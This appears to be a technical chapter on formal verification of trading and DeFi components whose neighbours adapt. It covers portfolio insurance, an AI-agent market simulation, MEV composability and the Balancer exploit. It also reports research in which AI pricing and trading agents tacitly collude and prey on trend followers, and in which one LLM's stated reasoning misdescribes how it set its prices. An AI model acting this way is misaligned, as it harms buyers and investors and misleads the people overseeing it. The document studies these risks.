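In an earlier crash, on 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. According to figures in Kohli's *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), investors then had $60–90 billion of shares under *portfolio insurance*, a set of formulas meant to keep a portfolio's value above a chosen floor by selling shares as prices fell. These formulas could cause trouble even without the predatory traders whom Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe.

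A simple version works as follows. Let W be the portfolio's value and F the floor. The cushion is C = W − F, and the investor holds m times the cushion in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall by a fraction d before the investor can trade again, the portfolio loses mCd, so the new cushion is

C′ = C × (1 − md).

The cushion stays at or above zero exactly when d ≤ 1/m. This gives an assume-guarantee contract. The assumption A is that prices never fall by more than 1/m between consecutive trades, and the guarantee G is that the portfolio never drops below its floor.

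A portfolio worth 100 with a floor of 80 and m = 5 has a cushion of 20, so the investor starts with the full 100 in shares. If prices fall by 1%, the shares are worth 99 and the cushion is 19. The formula now gives 95 in shares, so the investor sells 4. After twenty falls of 1%, with a sale after each, the portfolio is still worth about 87. But if the market instead drops by 22% before the investor can sell anything, the portfolio is worth 78 and the insurance has failed to keep it above the floor.

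The proof needs prices that move in small steps, with a buyer at every step. One small investor can reasonably assume this. When many investors use the same formula, a small fall makes all of them sell at once, and there may be no buyers until the price is much lower. The assumption then fails, even though each user's arithmetic is still correct. The CFTC's final report on the crash, CFTC (1988), recorded strains on exchanges' control systems and on banks, although no system failed and no wider economic crisis followed.

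### A feedback multiplier

In both crashes, selling led to more selling. The simplest model supposes that each unit of selling triggers b further units. One initial unit then triggers b more, those trigger b², and so on. Call the total S:

S = 1 + b + b² + b³ + …

Multiplying by b gives bS = b + b² + b³ + …, which is the same series without its first term. So S − bS = 1, and

S = 1 / (1 − b), for b below 1.

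If b is 0.5, the initial sale leads to total sales of twice its size. At 0.9 the multiplier is 10 and at 0.95 it is 20, so when b is close to 1, a small error in measuring it greatly changes the predicted total. If b is 1 or more, the sum is infinite, and the selling continues until something outside the formula stops it, such as new buyers, a trading halt or sellers running out of assets. The volume model above has the same form, with b = 0.09 × (1 + h).

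To see how this affects a proof of the verified seller's contract, suppose the seller's own orders lower the price by 0.2% per lot, and other traders' reactions multiply that fall by 1/(1 − b) before the next lot.

| b | Multiplier | Price fall per lot | Proceeds from ten lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20% | 98.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.25% | 98.6% |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 0.33% | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.40% | 97.8% |
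| 0.8 | 5 | 1.00% | 94.7% |

The original assumption of 0.2% is false for any b above zero, but the 98% guarantee holds until b is about 0.45. A designer who can justify an upper limit on b could therefore write that limit into the contract and keep the proof.

But b can change during a crash. Crypto exchanges lend traders money to buy more than they could otherwise afford. If the price falls far enough to endanger the loan, the exchange automatically sells the trader's position. On 10 October 2025, after the US threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods, these forced sales spread across the market. Exchanges closed positions worth about $19 billion within a day, according to widely reported estimates. That figure includes positions that the initial news alone would have wiped out, so it doesn't measure how much selling the cascade added.

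For an invented example, suppose each $50 million of selling lowers the price by 1%, and each 1% fall forces exchanges to sell positions worth $40 million. Then b is 40/50 = 0.8, and an initial sale of $100 million leads to $500 million of selling in total. If many traders have similar loans, each 1% fall within some price range may force $60 million of sales. In that range b is 1.2, and every round of selling is larger than the last. The cascade slows only once the price has fallen through the range. Because b depends on how many positions would be forcibly sold at prices just below the current one, its average from quieter days would be a poor guide to whether this could happen.

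### AI-managed portfolios

Kohli, an independent researcher, published a model in October 2026 of what might happen if AI agents managed many people's savings. The model's multiplier is 1/(1 − κ), which is the same formula with b split into measurable parts:

κ = π × ε × λ × α / D.

Here α is the share of the market that AI agents manage, and π is the fraction of that money under an automatic risk rule. The rule's sensitivity ε is the amount it trades per unit of price change, as a fraction of the money it manages. The ratio λ/D is the price change caused by selling a given share of the market. For the portfolio-insurance formula, ε = (m − 1)e, where e is the fraction of the portfolio held in shares.

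With m = 5 and everything in shares, ε is 4. Suppose that selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 5%, so λ/D = 5, and that all the AI-managed money follows the formula. If that money is 2% of the market, κ is 4 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.4 and an initial price fall grows by a factor of 1.67. If it is 5% of the market, which Kohli calls the critical share, κ reaches 1. Above that share, the formula predicts an endless cascade.

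The full simulation resamples blocks of real daily returns from 1990 to 2022 for 20 large US shares. Thousands of simulated clients each have an agent that forms a view of the market, chooses a portfolio, runs a daily risk check and trades at once. The agents are rule-following programs whose views are correlated about as strongly as those of real language models. Half of them reduce their holdings when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve their holdings after a loss of 15%. In this version, price impact follows a square-root law, so four times as much selling moves the price only twice as far. Cascades tend to fade out because each extra sale moves the price less.

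Kohli measured the damage as the five-day market fall caused by the agents' own trading, at the level exceeded only in the worst 1% of cases. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. It grew roughly with the square root of the agents' share, and no critical share appeared in that range. Year-round volatility barely rose, from 19.5% without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a regulator watching volatility alone would have missed the problem.

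For comparison, the simulation also included an older kind of automated adviser with the same views, which reviewed each client about once a month on staggered dates. The AI agents caused a fall about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large, but the estimates are imprecise. At a share of 5%, the ratio was 1.82 ± 0.79.

Kohli found that market-wide falls came from risk rules that made many agents reduce their holdings at the same time, rather than from millions of clients relying on the same few AI models. Based on a chatbot market in which one provider has 80.5% of usage, Kohli calculated that the agents' views were only as diverse as those of about two independent investors. Spreading the clients over ten equal providers made no measurable difference to market-wide falls, because agents with similar opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. This crowded individual shares without lowering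 the whole market. Combining different risk limits for clients, trades spread over five days and a cap on the agents' daily trading cut market-wide falls by 63%.

Concentration did matter when a provider made a mistake. A five-day error in the largest provider's views, affecting 80% of agents, lowered the market by 1.05%. The same error at one of ten equal providers lowered it by 0.19%.

Kohli also replayed past crises with AI agents managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 crash, the agents added 8.6 percentage points to the 39.7% fall in the 20 shares. In 2008 they made the low slightly shallower, because they had sold early and started buying again before the bottom.

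The feedback multiplier explained little of this. Even in a version where impact was proportional to sales and every agent had a risk rule, the estimated κ reached only 0.06, for a multiplier of 1.06. An index that left κ out predicted later falls across 240 simulated economies just as well as one that included it. How much the agents sold at the same moment in response to the same signal mattered more. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) gives a different multiplier for that effect, 1 + (N − 1)ρ for N similar traders, where ρ is the share of the variation in their strategies that comes from common factors. With ten traders and ρ = 0.5, it equals 5.5. Unlike 1/(1 − b), it does not depend on later rounds of selling, because the traders all respond directly to the shared signal.

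The low κ depends on how the simulation models other investors. They appear only as a formula that turns the agents' orders into price changes, so they can't sell ahead of the agents or compete to buy from them. The agents also don't learn to coordinate with one another. In one robustness test, the other investors could withdraw as volatility rose, which at most doubled the effect of each day's trades on prices. The simulated markets remained stable, but when Kohli raised the limit from double to triple, price distortions grew without bound in one of the three test economies.

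## Verified blockchain programs facing adversaries

Unlike a hedge fund's source code, most of the programs that trade on a blockchain, a record of accounts and transactions that many computers maintain together, are public. These programs, known as *smart contracts*, hold assets and run whenever somebody calls them. They are unrelated to assume-guarantee contracts. Their public code makes them good candidates for verification, but it also means their designers can't follow Brunnermeier and Pedersen's advice to keep trading rules confidential.

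An *automated market maker* is a program that holds a pool of two assets and trades with anybody, using a formula to work out the price. Under the common constant-product formula, a pool with x of one asset and y of the other takes in Δx and pays out Δy so that

(x + Δx) × (y − Δy) = x × y.

The price is the ratio of the two holdings, so every trade changes it. A *price oracle* is any source a program uses to look up a price, and many programs use a pool as one.

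### A bet on a pool's price

Suppose a pool holds 100 tokens and $100,000, so a token costs $1,000. A second program holds $10,000 and offers a bet. A player stakes another $10,000 and can collect the whole $20,000 if the pool's price exceeds $1,400 at any time that month. An attacker can win immediately:

1. Stake $10,000 on the bet.
2. Buy tokens from the pool for $20,000. The pool now has $120,000, so it keeps 10,000,000 / 120,000 = 83.33 tokens and pays out 16.67. The price is 120,000 / 83.33 = $1,440.
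3. Collect $20,000 from the bet.
4. Sell the 16.67 tokens back to the pool for $20,000, which returns the price to $1,000.

If the pool charges a 0.3% fee on each trade, the attacker gets back about $19,900 in the last step. Moving the price therefore costs about $100, and the attacker makes about $9,900.

The attacker can put all four steps into one transaction, which the blockchain either carries out completely or cancels. Nobody else can trade between the steps, so the attacker avoids the risks of a trader who pushes down a share price and hopes to buy back cheaply. If the bet used the pool's average price over an hour, the attacker would have to leave the price at $1,440 while other people sold into it.

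The attacker needs some money to start with. To multiply a pool's price by r, the attacker must multiply its dollars by √r, so reaching $1,400 takes $100,000 × (√1.4 − 1), or about $18,300 before fees. But the attacker can borrow this money through a *flash loan*, which some programs offer with no collateral and no fixed limit because the borrower must repay within the same transaction. A deeper pool is better protection. If the pool were a hundred times larger, moving the price to $1,440 would cost about $10,000, roughly as much as the prize. Even then, ten such bets on the same pool would be worth attacking together, because one price movement would win them all.

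Both programs meet their specifications throughout. The pool guarantees that the product of its two holdings never falls, and the bet guarantees a payout if the pool's price exceeds $1,400. The bet's designer also assumed that this price reflects what people elsewhere would pay for the token. The pool's guarantee can't justify that assumption, because it implies nothing about prices elsewhere.

### ε-composability

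*Clockwork Finance* (Babel, Daian and colleagues, 2023) analysed a similar bet and proposed a general test for such combinations. The test uses *maximal extractable value* (MEV), the most an adversary can gain from a blockchain state by choosing, inserting and ordering transactions. Whoever assembles the next block of transactions decides their order, and could win the bet partly with other people's money by putting all the pending purchases of the token ahead of the pending sales.

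Let s be the state of the blockchain before somebody adds a new program, and s′ the state afterwards. The program is *ε-composable* in s, for a given adversary, if

MEV(s′) ≤ (1 + ε) × MEV(s).

With ε = 0, adding the program must not increase what the adversary can extract. The bet fails this test if the adversary has or can borrow enough money to move the price. It passes if the adversary's own money and the pending purchases together are too small to push the price past the threshold. The result therefore depends on the state as well as the code. Even two copies of the same pool can fail, because an adversary can buy from one and sell to the other if their prices differ.

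Babel and colleagues built a tool that searches for these attacks without a preprogrammed strategy. They modelled four widely used trading and lending programs, and the tool found an average of $56 million a month in extractable value. The search takes a lot of computation because ten transactions can come in 3.6 million different orders, so the tool skips orders that must have the same effect as another. It can also prove upper limits on MEV, but only for a given list of transactions plus insertions that fit the user's templates.

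MEV is also calculated for a single state, so it leaves out gains from waiting. An adversary might earn 1 unit now but 10 after somebody else changes the state. Including such gains would have required knowing every other player's strategy, which the researchers considered unrealistic. Their model therefore lets the adversary choose among a huge number of plans but represents everybody else as a fixed list of pending transactions.

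*A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* (Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino, 2026) raises three objections to ε-composability. DeFi, or decentralised finance, means financial services built from blockchain programs.

- **The total can hide who loses.** Suppose an old and a new program each hold one token, and an adversary can take either token but not both. Adding the new program leaves total MEV at 1, so it is 0-composable, even though the adversary can empty it.
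- **Some programs give money away on purpose.** An airdrop lets anyone withdraw its balance. It depends on no other program, but it raises total MEV and so fails the test. If MEV was zero before, it fails for every ε.
- **The test covers the whole blockchain.** That may be far too much to analyse. If the extra MEV comes from older programs, the designer of the new one can't repair them.

The choice of ε causes a related problem. If the blockchain already has $99,000 of unrelated MEV, the vulnerable bet raises the total to $108,900 and passes with ε = 0.1. On a blockchain with no other MEV, the same bet fails for every ε.

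### Local MEV and non-interference

Bartoletti and colleagues therefore measure what particular programs can lose. Let S be a blockchain state, C a set of possible victims, and D the set of programs that the adversary may call directly. *Local MEV* is

MEV_D(S, C) = the largest fall in the value of C's holdings that the adversary can cause using only calls to D.

They value the holdings at fixed outside prices, so manipulating a pool doesn't change the measure itself. They also count losses that bring the adversary no profit, so the measure covers vandalism as well as theft.

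Now let Δ be the new programs, and S + Δ the state after somebody adds them. The existing state S is *MEV non-interfering* with Δ if

MEV_all(S + Δ, Δ) = MEV_Δ(S + Δ, Δ).

On the left, the adversary may call any program. On the right, it may call only the new ones, although these can still call older programs. If the two sides are equal, the surrounding programs don't help the adversary hurt the new ones. The bet fails this test because an adversary who can trade with the pool can take the bet's $10,000, while one who can call only the bet can take nothing. The airdrop passes because the adversary can empty it whether or not it can call the other programs.

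A lending program can fail in the same way. In an example from Bartoletti and colleagues, a borrower owes tokens worth 120 and has put up 200 collateral tokens worth 1 each. Anyone may repay the debt and take the collateral if the collateral's value falls below 144, which is 120% of the debt. The program gets the collateral's price from a pool that holds 100 collateral tokens and 100 units of currency. An adversary sells 100 collateral tokens to the pool, which cuts the price to 0.25 and the apparent value of the collateral to 50. The adversary then pays off the debt of 120, takes collateral worth 200 and reverses the first trade, so the lending program loses 80.

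Non-interference has two versions, one for adversaries with limited wealth and one for adversaries with unlimited wealth. The limited version counts only what the adversary's accounts hold in S. The unlimited version takes the maximum over every amount the adversary might hold, which is a sensible precaution when flash loans are available.

A program can pass the unlimited version and fail the limited one. Suppose a new pool's price is out of line with the outside market, so that a trader could profit by selling it token T. An adversary who has no T can exploit this only by first getting some from another pool, so the neighbour increases the possible loss. An adversary with unlimited wealth already has T and needs no neighbour, so the new pool passes the unlimited test even though this adversary can take money from it. Non-interference means that the neighbours add nothing to the possible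 loss, which may still be large.

A designer can prove non-interference without searching every attack by using one of several sufficient conditions. The simplest is that the new programs have nothing an adversary could take. Another is *observational invariance*, which requires that nothing the adversary does to the older programs can change the answers or payments that the new programs get from them. If the adversary has unlimited wealth, observational invariance is enough, and so is showing that the new programs don't depend on any of the older ones. If the adversary's wealth is limited, the designer must show both observational invariance and that no tokens can flow from the older programs into the new ones, since the adversary might need those tokens for the attack.

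The table gives the main results from Bartoletti and colleagues. "Fails" means they found at least one state in which the combination is unsafe by their definition.

| New program | Depends on | Limited wealth | Unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a price | A pool's price | Fails | Fails |
| Bet on a price | A price that only its owner can set | Passes | Passes |
| Lending program | A pool's price | Fails | Fails |
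| Lending program | An owner-set price and a fixed interest formula | Unclear | Passes |
| Constant-product pool | No other program | Fails | Passes |
| Router that passes trades on | Any two exchanges | Passes | Passes |

One entry is "unclear" because the paper is inconsistent. Its summary lists the combination as a pass, but according to its discussion, tokens might flow into the lending program, in which case the proof doesn't apply. The router passes because it never holds a balance, although it doesn't guarantee its users the best available price. The owner-set price protects the bet only against people other than the owner, so the designer now has to assume the owner is honest.

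This approach partly answers the worry that neighbours may respond to a component by doing something new. An adversary who sees that somebody is about to add a program could add a hostile one first. Bartoletti and colleagues proved that, in the unlimited case, this can't turn a pass into a fail if the new programs and everything they depend on treat all callers alike. The designer doesn't need to predict the hostile program, because the adversary could do the same damage by calling those programs directly. Worst-case synthesis also relies on maximising over every possible attack, to build a component that withstands any behaviour of its neighbours.

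The guarantee doesn't always cover combinations of programs, since two new programs may each pass alone but fail when both are added. The definition also leaves out other users' pending transactions, attacks that freeze assets without removing them, and attacks on the blockchain's own rules, such as selfish mining, in which miners withhold blocks to gain an unfair share of the rewards. Some of the proofs exclude programs that call ones added later, although real blockchains allow such calls.

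### The Balancer loss

On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited version 2 of Balancer, an exchange made up of automated market makers. They stole $121.1 million, of which rescuers protected or recovered $45.7 million. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* reports these figures from Balancer's review. Several firms had reviewed Balancer's code, and one, Certora, had formally verified parts of it.

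Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) lists three programs in the scope of that work, including ComposableStablePool, the type that made up most of the attackers' targets. It describes the code as correct "with respect to the formal rules" that the Balancer and Certora teams had written. After the theft, Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explained what the main rules were. Depositors in a Balancer pool receive shares in it, and Certora had proved two properties of those shares:

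- Users' balances never add up to more than the total number of shares.
- Nobody can create new shares without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

Neither property limits how much a pool can lose in a single swap. Certora had also replaced some of the pool's arithmetic with a simpler abstraction to make the proofs manageable, and it acknowledged that this can hide small rounding errors.

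The flaw was in the rounding. When a trader asked for a fixed amount of an asset, the program multiplied that amount by an exchange rate and rounded down. It should have rounded up, because undercounting the withdrawal made the pool charge too little. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, give an example from the attack in which the rate was about 1.058. At that rate, 17 units should count as 17.99, but the program counted 17, an error of 5.5%. For 17 million units, the error would be less than one part in ten million.

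Rounding errors are too small to matter when a pool holds its usual balances, so the adversary first had to nearly empty one. Balancer let traders make a series of swaps and settle only the net result at the end. In these pools, traders could also exchange shares for the underlying assets, so the adversary could hand over shares it didn't yet own and take out most of the assets. It then made many small swaps, and because the balances were so low, the rounding errors were large enough to reduce the value of the pool and its shares. Finally, the adversary paid the reduced price for the shares it owed and kept the difference.

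Reviewers had come close to finding this. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) recounts that the firm reported a rounding problem in a related type of pool in October 2021, but couldn't tell whether it was exploitable and marked it "undetermined severity". The firm's September 2022 review of the composable pools explicitly excluded the library that did the arithmetic.

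According to Brener and colleagues, a comment beside the rounding function once stated that there would be no rounding error unless another part of the program overrode the scaling factor. This was in effect an assume-guarantee contract written in English. From July 2021, Balancer's developers broke the assumption by adding types of pool that overrode the scaling factor to include exchange rates. No formal proof depended on the comment, so no tool reported the conflict.

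### Specification gaps and changed environments

The Balancer theft was mainly a *specification gap*, meaning that the proved guarantee left out something the users needed. It looks like a case of neighbours adapting because an intelligent adversary found an unusual sequence of trades, but anyone was allowed to make those trades, so the adversary didn't have to break an assumption about users. Both properties that Certora described could hold while the pool lost its money. In the notation of contracts, G was too weak, so the trace could lie inside both A and G.

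Trail of Bits notes that the largest crypto thefts of 2021 came from other weaknesses, such as stolen keys, and that rounding attacks became common only in 2023 and 2024. This change in attackers' methods may explain why the flaw went unused for four years, but not why it existed, since the same trades would have drained a vulnerable pool in 2021 if anyone had thought of them.

Designers can fix a specification gap by proving more properties. Certora has identified two that would have exposed the flaw: swapping one asset for another and back never leaves a trader with more than before, and no operation lowers the value of a share. A proof of either property that covers every sequence of trades and uses the program's actual arithmetic will still hold when attackers become more inventive. Such proofs can be difficult to produce. For version 3 of Balancer, Certora proved the first property only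 for simplified pools, because the full program was too complex for its prover.

A stronger specification would not protect the bet on the pool's price from manipulation. No program that reads only the pool's current holdings could meet a requirement never to pay out on a manipulated price, because those holdings are the same at $1,440 whether many people want the token or one attacker is about to sell it back.

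## Other AI systems as neighbours

A learning system can find a profitable response to a component by trial and error, without anyone planning it, whereas somebody had to work out the attack on the bet. The firm running the system may then be unable to tell the component's designers what the system will do next. Learning systems that share a market also adapt to one another.

Many experiments on such systems use *Q-learning*. The program keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each for the long-run profit from taking action a in situation s. After each action it records its profit π and the new situation s′, and updates the estimate:

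Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (π + ρ × the largest Q(s′, a′)).

Here α is the weight on new experience, ρ is the weight on future profit, and a′ ranges over the actions available next. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, which it does less often as it learns.

### Pricing algorithms

Suppose a verified purchasing program has to buy 1,000 parts for at most $11,000. It always picks the cheaper of two sellers, and its proof assumes that competition keeps the lower price at or below $11. If the sellers' pricing algorithms both learn to charge $13, the program still buys at the lowest price offered, but it spends $13,000.

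Pricing algorithms can learn to collude without being told to. Much of the later research builds on a simulation that Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, in which independent Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that such programs can settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating. They learn to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own, which makes undercutting unprofitable. Economists call this *tacit collusion* because it works like a cartel but involves no agreement.

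Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for the same effect among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Among stations that adopted the software, profit margins rose only at those with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted. Better demand prediction alone should have helped stations without competitors too. The pattern therefore suggests that the software weakened competition, though it doesn't show what the algorithms had learned.

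Q-learning often needs a long training period, and competitors may be able to exploit a seller that uses it, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Language models avoid the training and take instructions in ordinary language. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine of them as sellers in markets with two or three firms and compared each model's written reasoning with the factors that drove its prices. The most collusive model's reasoning included an open intention to cooperate, but was inaccurate about how the model chose its prices. The model with the most accurate reasoning about its pricing also kept prices above the Nash equilibrium. A purchaser who could read the sellers' reasoning would therefore have no guarantee of competitive prices.

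These experiments may overstate the problem. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, while real firms have different models, private prompts and unequal information. The purchaser's assumption may be easier to defend if its suppliers use different systems, but the purchaser would still need evidence about those suppliers.

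### Traders that learn to hold back

Traders can collude by placing smaller orders. Suppose two traders privately learn that an asset usually worth $100 is worth $110 today. Each share they order raises the price by $1, and everybody trades at the final price. If the first trader orders x shares and the second orders y, the first earns (10 − x − y) × x dollars.

| | Shares each | Final price | Profit each |
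|---|---|---|---|
| Competing (Nash equilibrium) | 3.33 | $106.67 | $11.11 |
| Acting as a cartel | 2.50 | $105.00 | $12.50 |

If one trader orders 2.5 shares, the other does best by ordering 3.75, which earns $14.06, or $1.56 more than the cartel profit. But suppose two periods of ordinary competition follow, each earning a trader $1.39 less than the cartel would, and traders value each period's profit at 95% of the previous one's. The trader who ordered more then loses 1.39 × (0.95 + 0.95²) = $2.57, so exceeding the cartel's order is unprofitable if the other trader notices.

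Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put two Q-learning programs in a market of this kind. It also contained noise traders, who place random orders, and a market maker that adjusted its pricing to past data. Each program knew the previous period's price and value as well as the current value, and chose from 15 order sizes. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times and waited until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods. They measured collusion by

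Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the programs' average profit, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the profit of a perfect cartel. With little noise, Δ was about 0.75 and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The figures in the table give nearly the same result, since three quarters of the way from $11.11 to $12.50 is an increase of 9.4%.

To find out what sustained the collusion, the researchers injected an unexpected order that moved the price. After a large enough move, the programs followed the punishment strategy from the example, trading more aggressively for about two periods and then returning to smaller orders.

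With a lot of noise, the programs couldn't detect cheating, but they still earned more than they would have by competing. A large order sometimes lost heavily because of an unlucky noise trade. The program then lowered its profit estimate for that order size and stopped using it, so the estimate never recovered. A lucky result did less lasting damage, because the program kept using that order size and corrected its estimate. As a result, both programs settled on small orders. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". It gets stronger as noise increases, so making prices noisier could break up collusion that depends on detecting cheating but encourage this kind.

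Either way, the collusion breaks the assumption that informed traders compete until the price is close to the asset's value. In the example, a component that uses the market price as an estimate of value is wrong by $5 instead of $3.33.

The simulations needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade a second, day and night, that would take between about eight months and 1,600 years, though trading every millisecond would take a thousandth of the time. The two programs also used the same algorithm with the same settings. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that such results should carry over to real markets because the programs can't distinguish a simulation from a real market. But the simulated market kept the same rules throughout, and few real markets would stay unchanged for that long.

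### Exploiting trend followers

A second project gave the speculating programs a planning module, which predicts how their trades will change later prices. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that also includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The programs learned to push the price too far together and then close their positions at those investors' expense. Knowledge at Wharton reported the work in October in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

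Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $102. The speculators buy until the price reaches $104. Trend followers see the rise and buy too, at an average of $105, and the speculators sell to them. When the price returns to $102, the trend followers have lost $3 a share.

This is harder to coordinate than placing smaller orders. Once the bubble is large, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator who didn't take part. When feedback trading was strong, the programs overcame both problems without communicating, by using a more elaborate version of the price-trigger strategy.

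The portfolio-insurance formula from 1987 is a positive-feedback rule. A program that provably follows it would be a suitable target, especially if its contract assumes that price changes reflect news about the asset. There is no evidence yet that AI traders target such programs in real markets. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they would have difficulty finding such evidence.

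### Herding and independent order flow

Many trading models assume that one period's orders are independent of the last. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, shows how this can fail while the usual risk measures stay the same. In the model, the return in period t is

rₜ = β × sign(rₜ₋₁) + ηₜ,

where ηₜ is random news with standard deviation s. If β is positive, the agents follow the last price move, which is called herding. If β is negative, they trade against it.

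Markets with +β (herding) and −β (trading against the last move) have the same volatility and can have the same trading volume, but runs of falls last longer under herding. With normally distributed news and β = s, the probability that another fall follows a fall is 0.84 under herding and 0.16 when agents trade against the last move. The average run of falls therefore lasts 1/(1 − 0.84) ≈ 6.3 periods under herding and 1/(1 − 0.16) ≈ 1.2 periods otherwise.

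Suppose the verified seller's designers rely on ten price falls in a row being rare. If moves are independent, the chance is (½)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. Under herding it is ½ × 0.84⁹, or about one in ten. The designers could detect the difference from the order of the price moves, but not from a limit on volatility. Aldridge proves that a test of how often consecutive moves have the same sign identifies herding, with error probability δ, from 9 × (s/β)² × ln(1/δ) observations. For weak herding, with β = s/10 and a 5% error rate, the test needs about 2,700 observations, and the agents' behaviour would have to stay the same throughout.

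Profit-seeking traders don't correct the herding in this model because they earn more by joining the herd than by opposing it. Market makers do oppose it, but once enough traders have joined, they all leave at once and come back only after the herd has shrunk well below that size.

The evidence from real prices is weaker. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three kinds of agent on hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. One sought risk-adjusted returns, one got a bonus for frequent trading, which stood in for manipulation, and one got a bonus for following trends. The trend followers had frequent, short periods of stress, while those rewarded for frequent trading had fewer, longer ones.

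These results apply to the agents' own portfolios, not to the market, because the researchers trained each kind of agent separately and its trades had no effect on prices. Aldridge's theory paper also shows that a simple trend follower can't have long periods of stress, because it sells half its maximum holding after each fall and has nothing left after two. The findings come from one training run per setting and a visual comparison of charts, although the methods section mentions five runs. In the price data, hourly returns were almost uncorrelated, and spells of large falls lasted 1.09 to 1.13 hours on average, compared with 1.02 to 1.04 if such hours were independent. The researchers attribute the clustering to changing volatility. At this time scale, the three markets show little sign of the strong herding in the theoretical example.

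The verified component can also break a neighbour's assumption. Standard formulas for market makers assume that order flow is stationary, meaning that its statistical pattern stays the same. *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (Moret and Lillo, 2026) found in simulations that persistent one-way orders made market makers using these formulas unprofitable. Large automated orders may cause this kind of flow in practice. A learning market maker became profitable again after training on such periods, with an extra signal that estimated which kind of flow it was facing. A verified seller's steady selling would probably change the prices that such a market maker offered it.

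### Neighbours that can read the component's code

When programs can read one another, a neighbour does not have to learn a component's strategy from its trades. The funds North and South are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both sell fast and each recover 97%, although each would recover 99% if both sold slowly. If only one sells fast, it recovers 99.5% and the other recovers 96%.

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of such games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing an action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs from which neither player can gain by submitting a different one. Suppose both funds submit this:

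*If the other program's text is identical to mine, sell slowly. Otherwise, sell fast.*

The texts match, so both funds recover 99%. If North submits anything else, South's program sells fast and North recovers at most 97%. Cooperation is now an equilibrium, even though the funds meet only once. Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it because, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes, two programs that always sell fast are also an equilibrium.

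The matching rule is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an extra comment in one program is enough to end the cooperation. A program can instead cooperate if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, even if their source code differs.

Programs can also simulate each other, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes. Such a program sells slowly straight away with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its choice. Two such programs start a chain of simulations, which ends when a simulated program sells slowly without simulating the other, and all the earlier ones copy it. With ε = 0.05, the chain has 20 steps on average. A fund that always sells fast against this program averages 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 99.5 ≈ 97.1%, less than the 99% it could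 have had.

The same mechanism can support a one-sided deal. Let both funds submit this:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, North sells slowly and South tosses a coin between slow and fast. Otherwise, sell fast.*

North now averages 97.5% and South 99.25%. North would prefer the equal arrangement, but it would get at most 97% by submitting another program. Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind, called a folk theorem. It implies that a program equilibrium can give these funds any pair of average recoveries they could reach by each choosing at random, as long as neither gets less than 97%.

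Cooperation between neighbours can also hurt the component. If the purchasing program's two suppliers could read each other's pricing code, a matching rule would let them keep prices high from the first day, without any learning.

All these arrangements require each side to be able to read the other's program. If South can read North's program but North can't read South's, North can't make its cooperation depend on South's code. South then sells fast, whatever North's program does. The seller with the forced-sale rule was exposed in the same way.

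### Asymmetric understanding

An AI neighbour may be able to predict a component whose designers can't predict the neighbour. Brunnermeier (2026) calls this *asymmetric understanding* in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper written for the August meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole.

Brunnermeier first defines understanding relative to a question. The question specifies a quantity to predict, the changes under which the prediction must stay valid, and a tolerance ε. Let R be someone's model of the world and a(R, i) its answer under change i. The person understands the matter if

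|a(R, i) − a(R′, i)| ≤ ε

for every relevant change i and every correct, more detailed model R′. In other words, more detail wouldn't change the answer enough to matter.

For the verified seller, the quantity is the price fall per lot and the change is the switch from manual selling to the program. The tolerance is about 0.16 percentage points, because the guarantee still holds if the price falls by 0.36% per lot instead of 0.2%. A more detailed model that includes predatory traders predicts a fall of 1%, which is 0.8 points more than 0.2% and so exceeds the tolerance. The firm's trading records, however accurate, therefore didn't give it an understanding of this question.

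Understanding is asymmetric when one party can predict the other's responses in this sense, but the other's best model of the first is systematically wrong. Two AI traders that can't predict each other don't meet this definition. Brunnermeier's example is the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. The asymmetry ended once they worked out the move's purpose.

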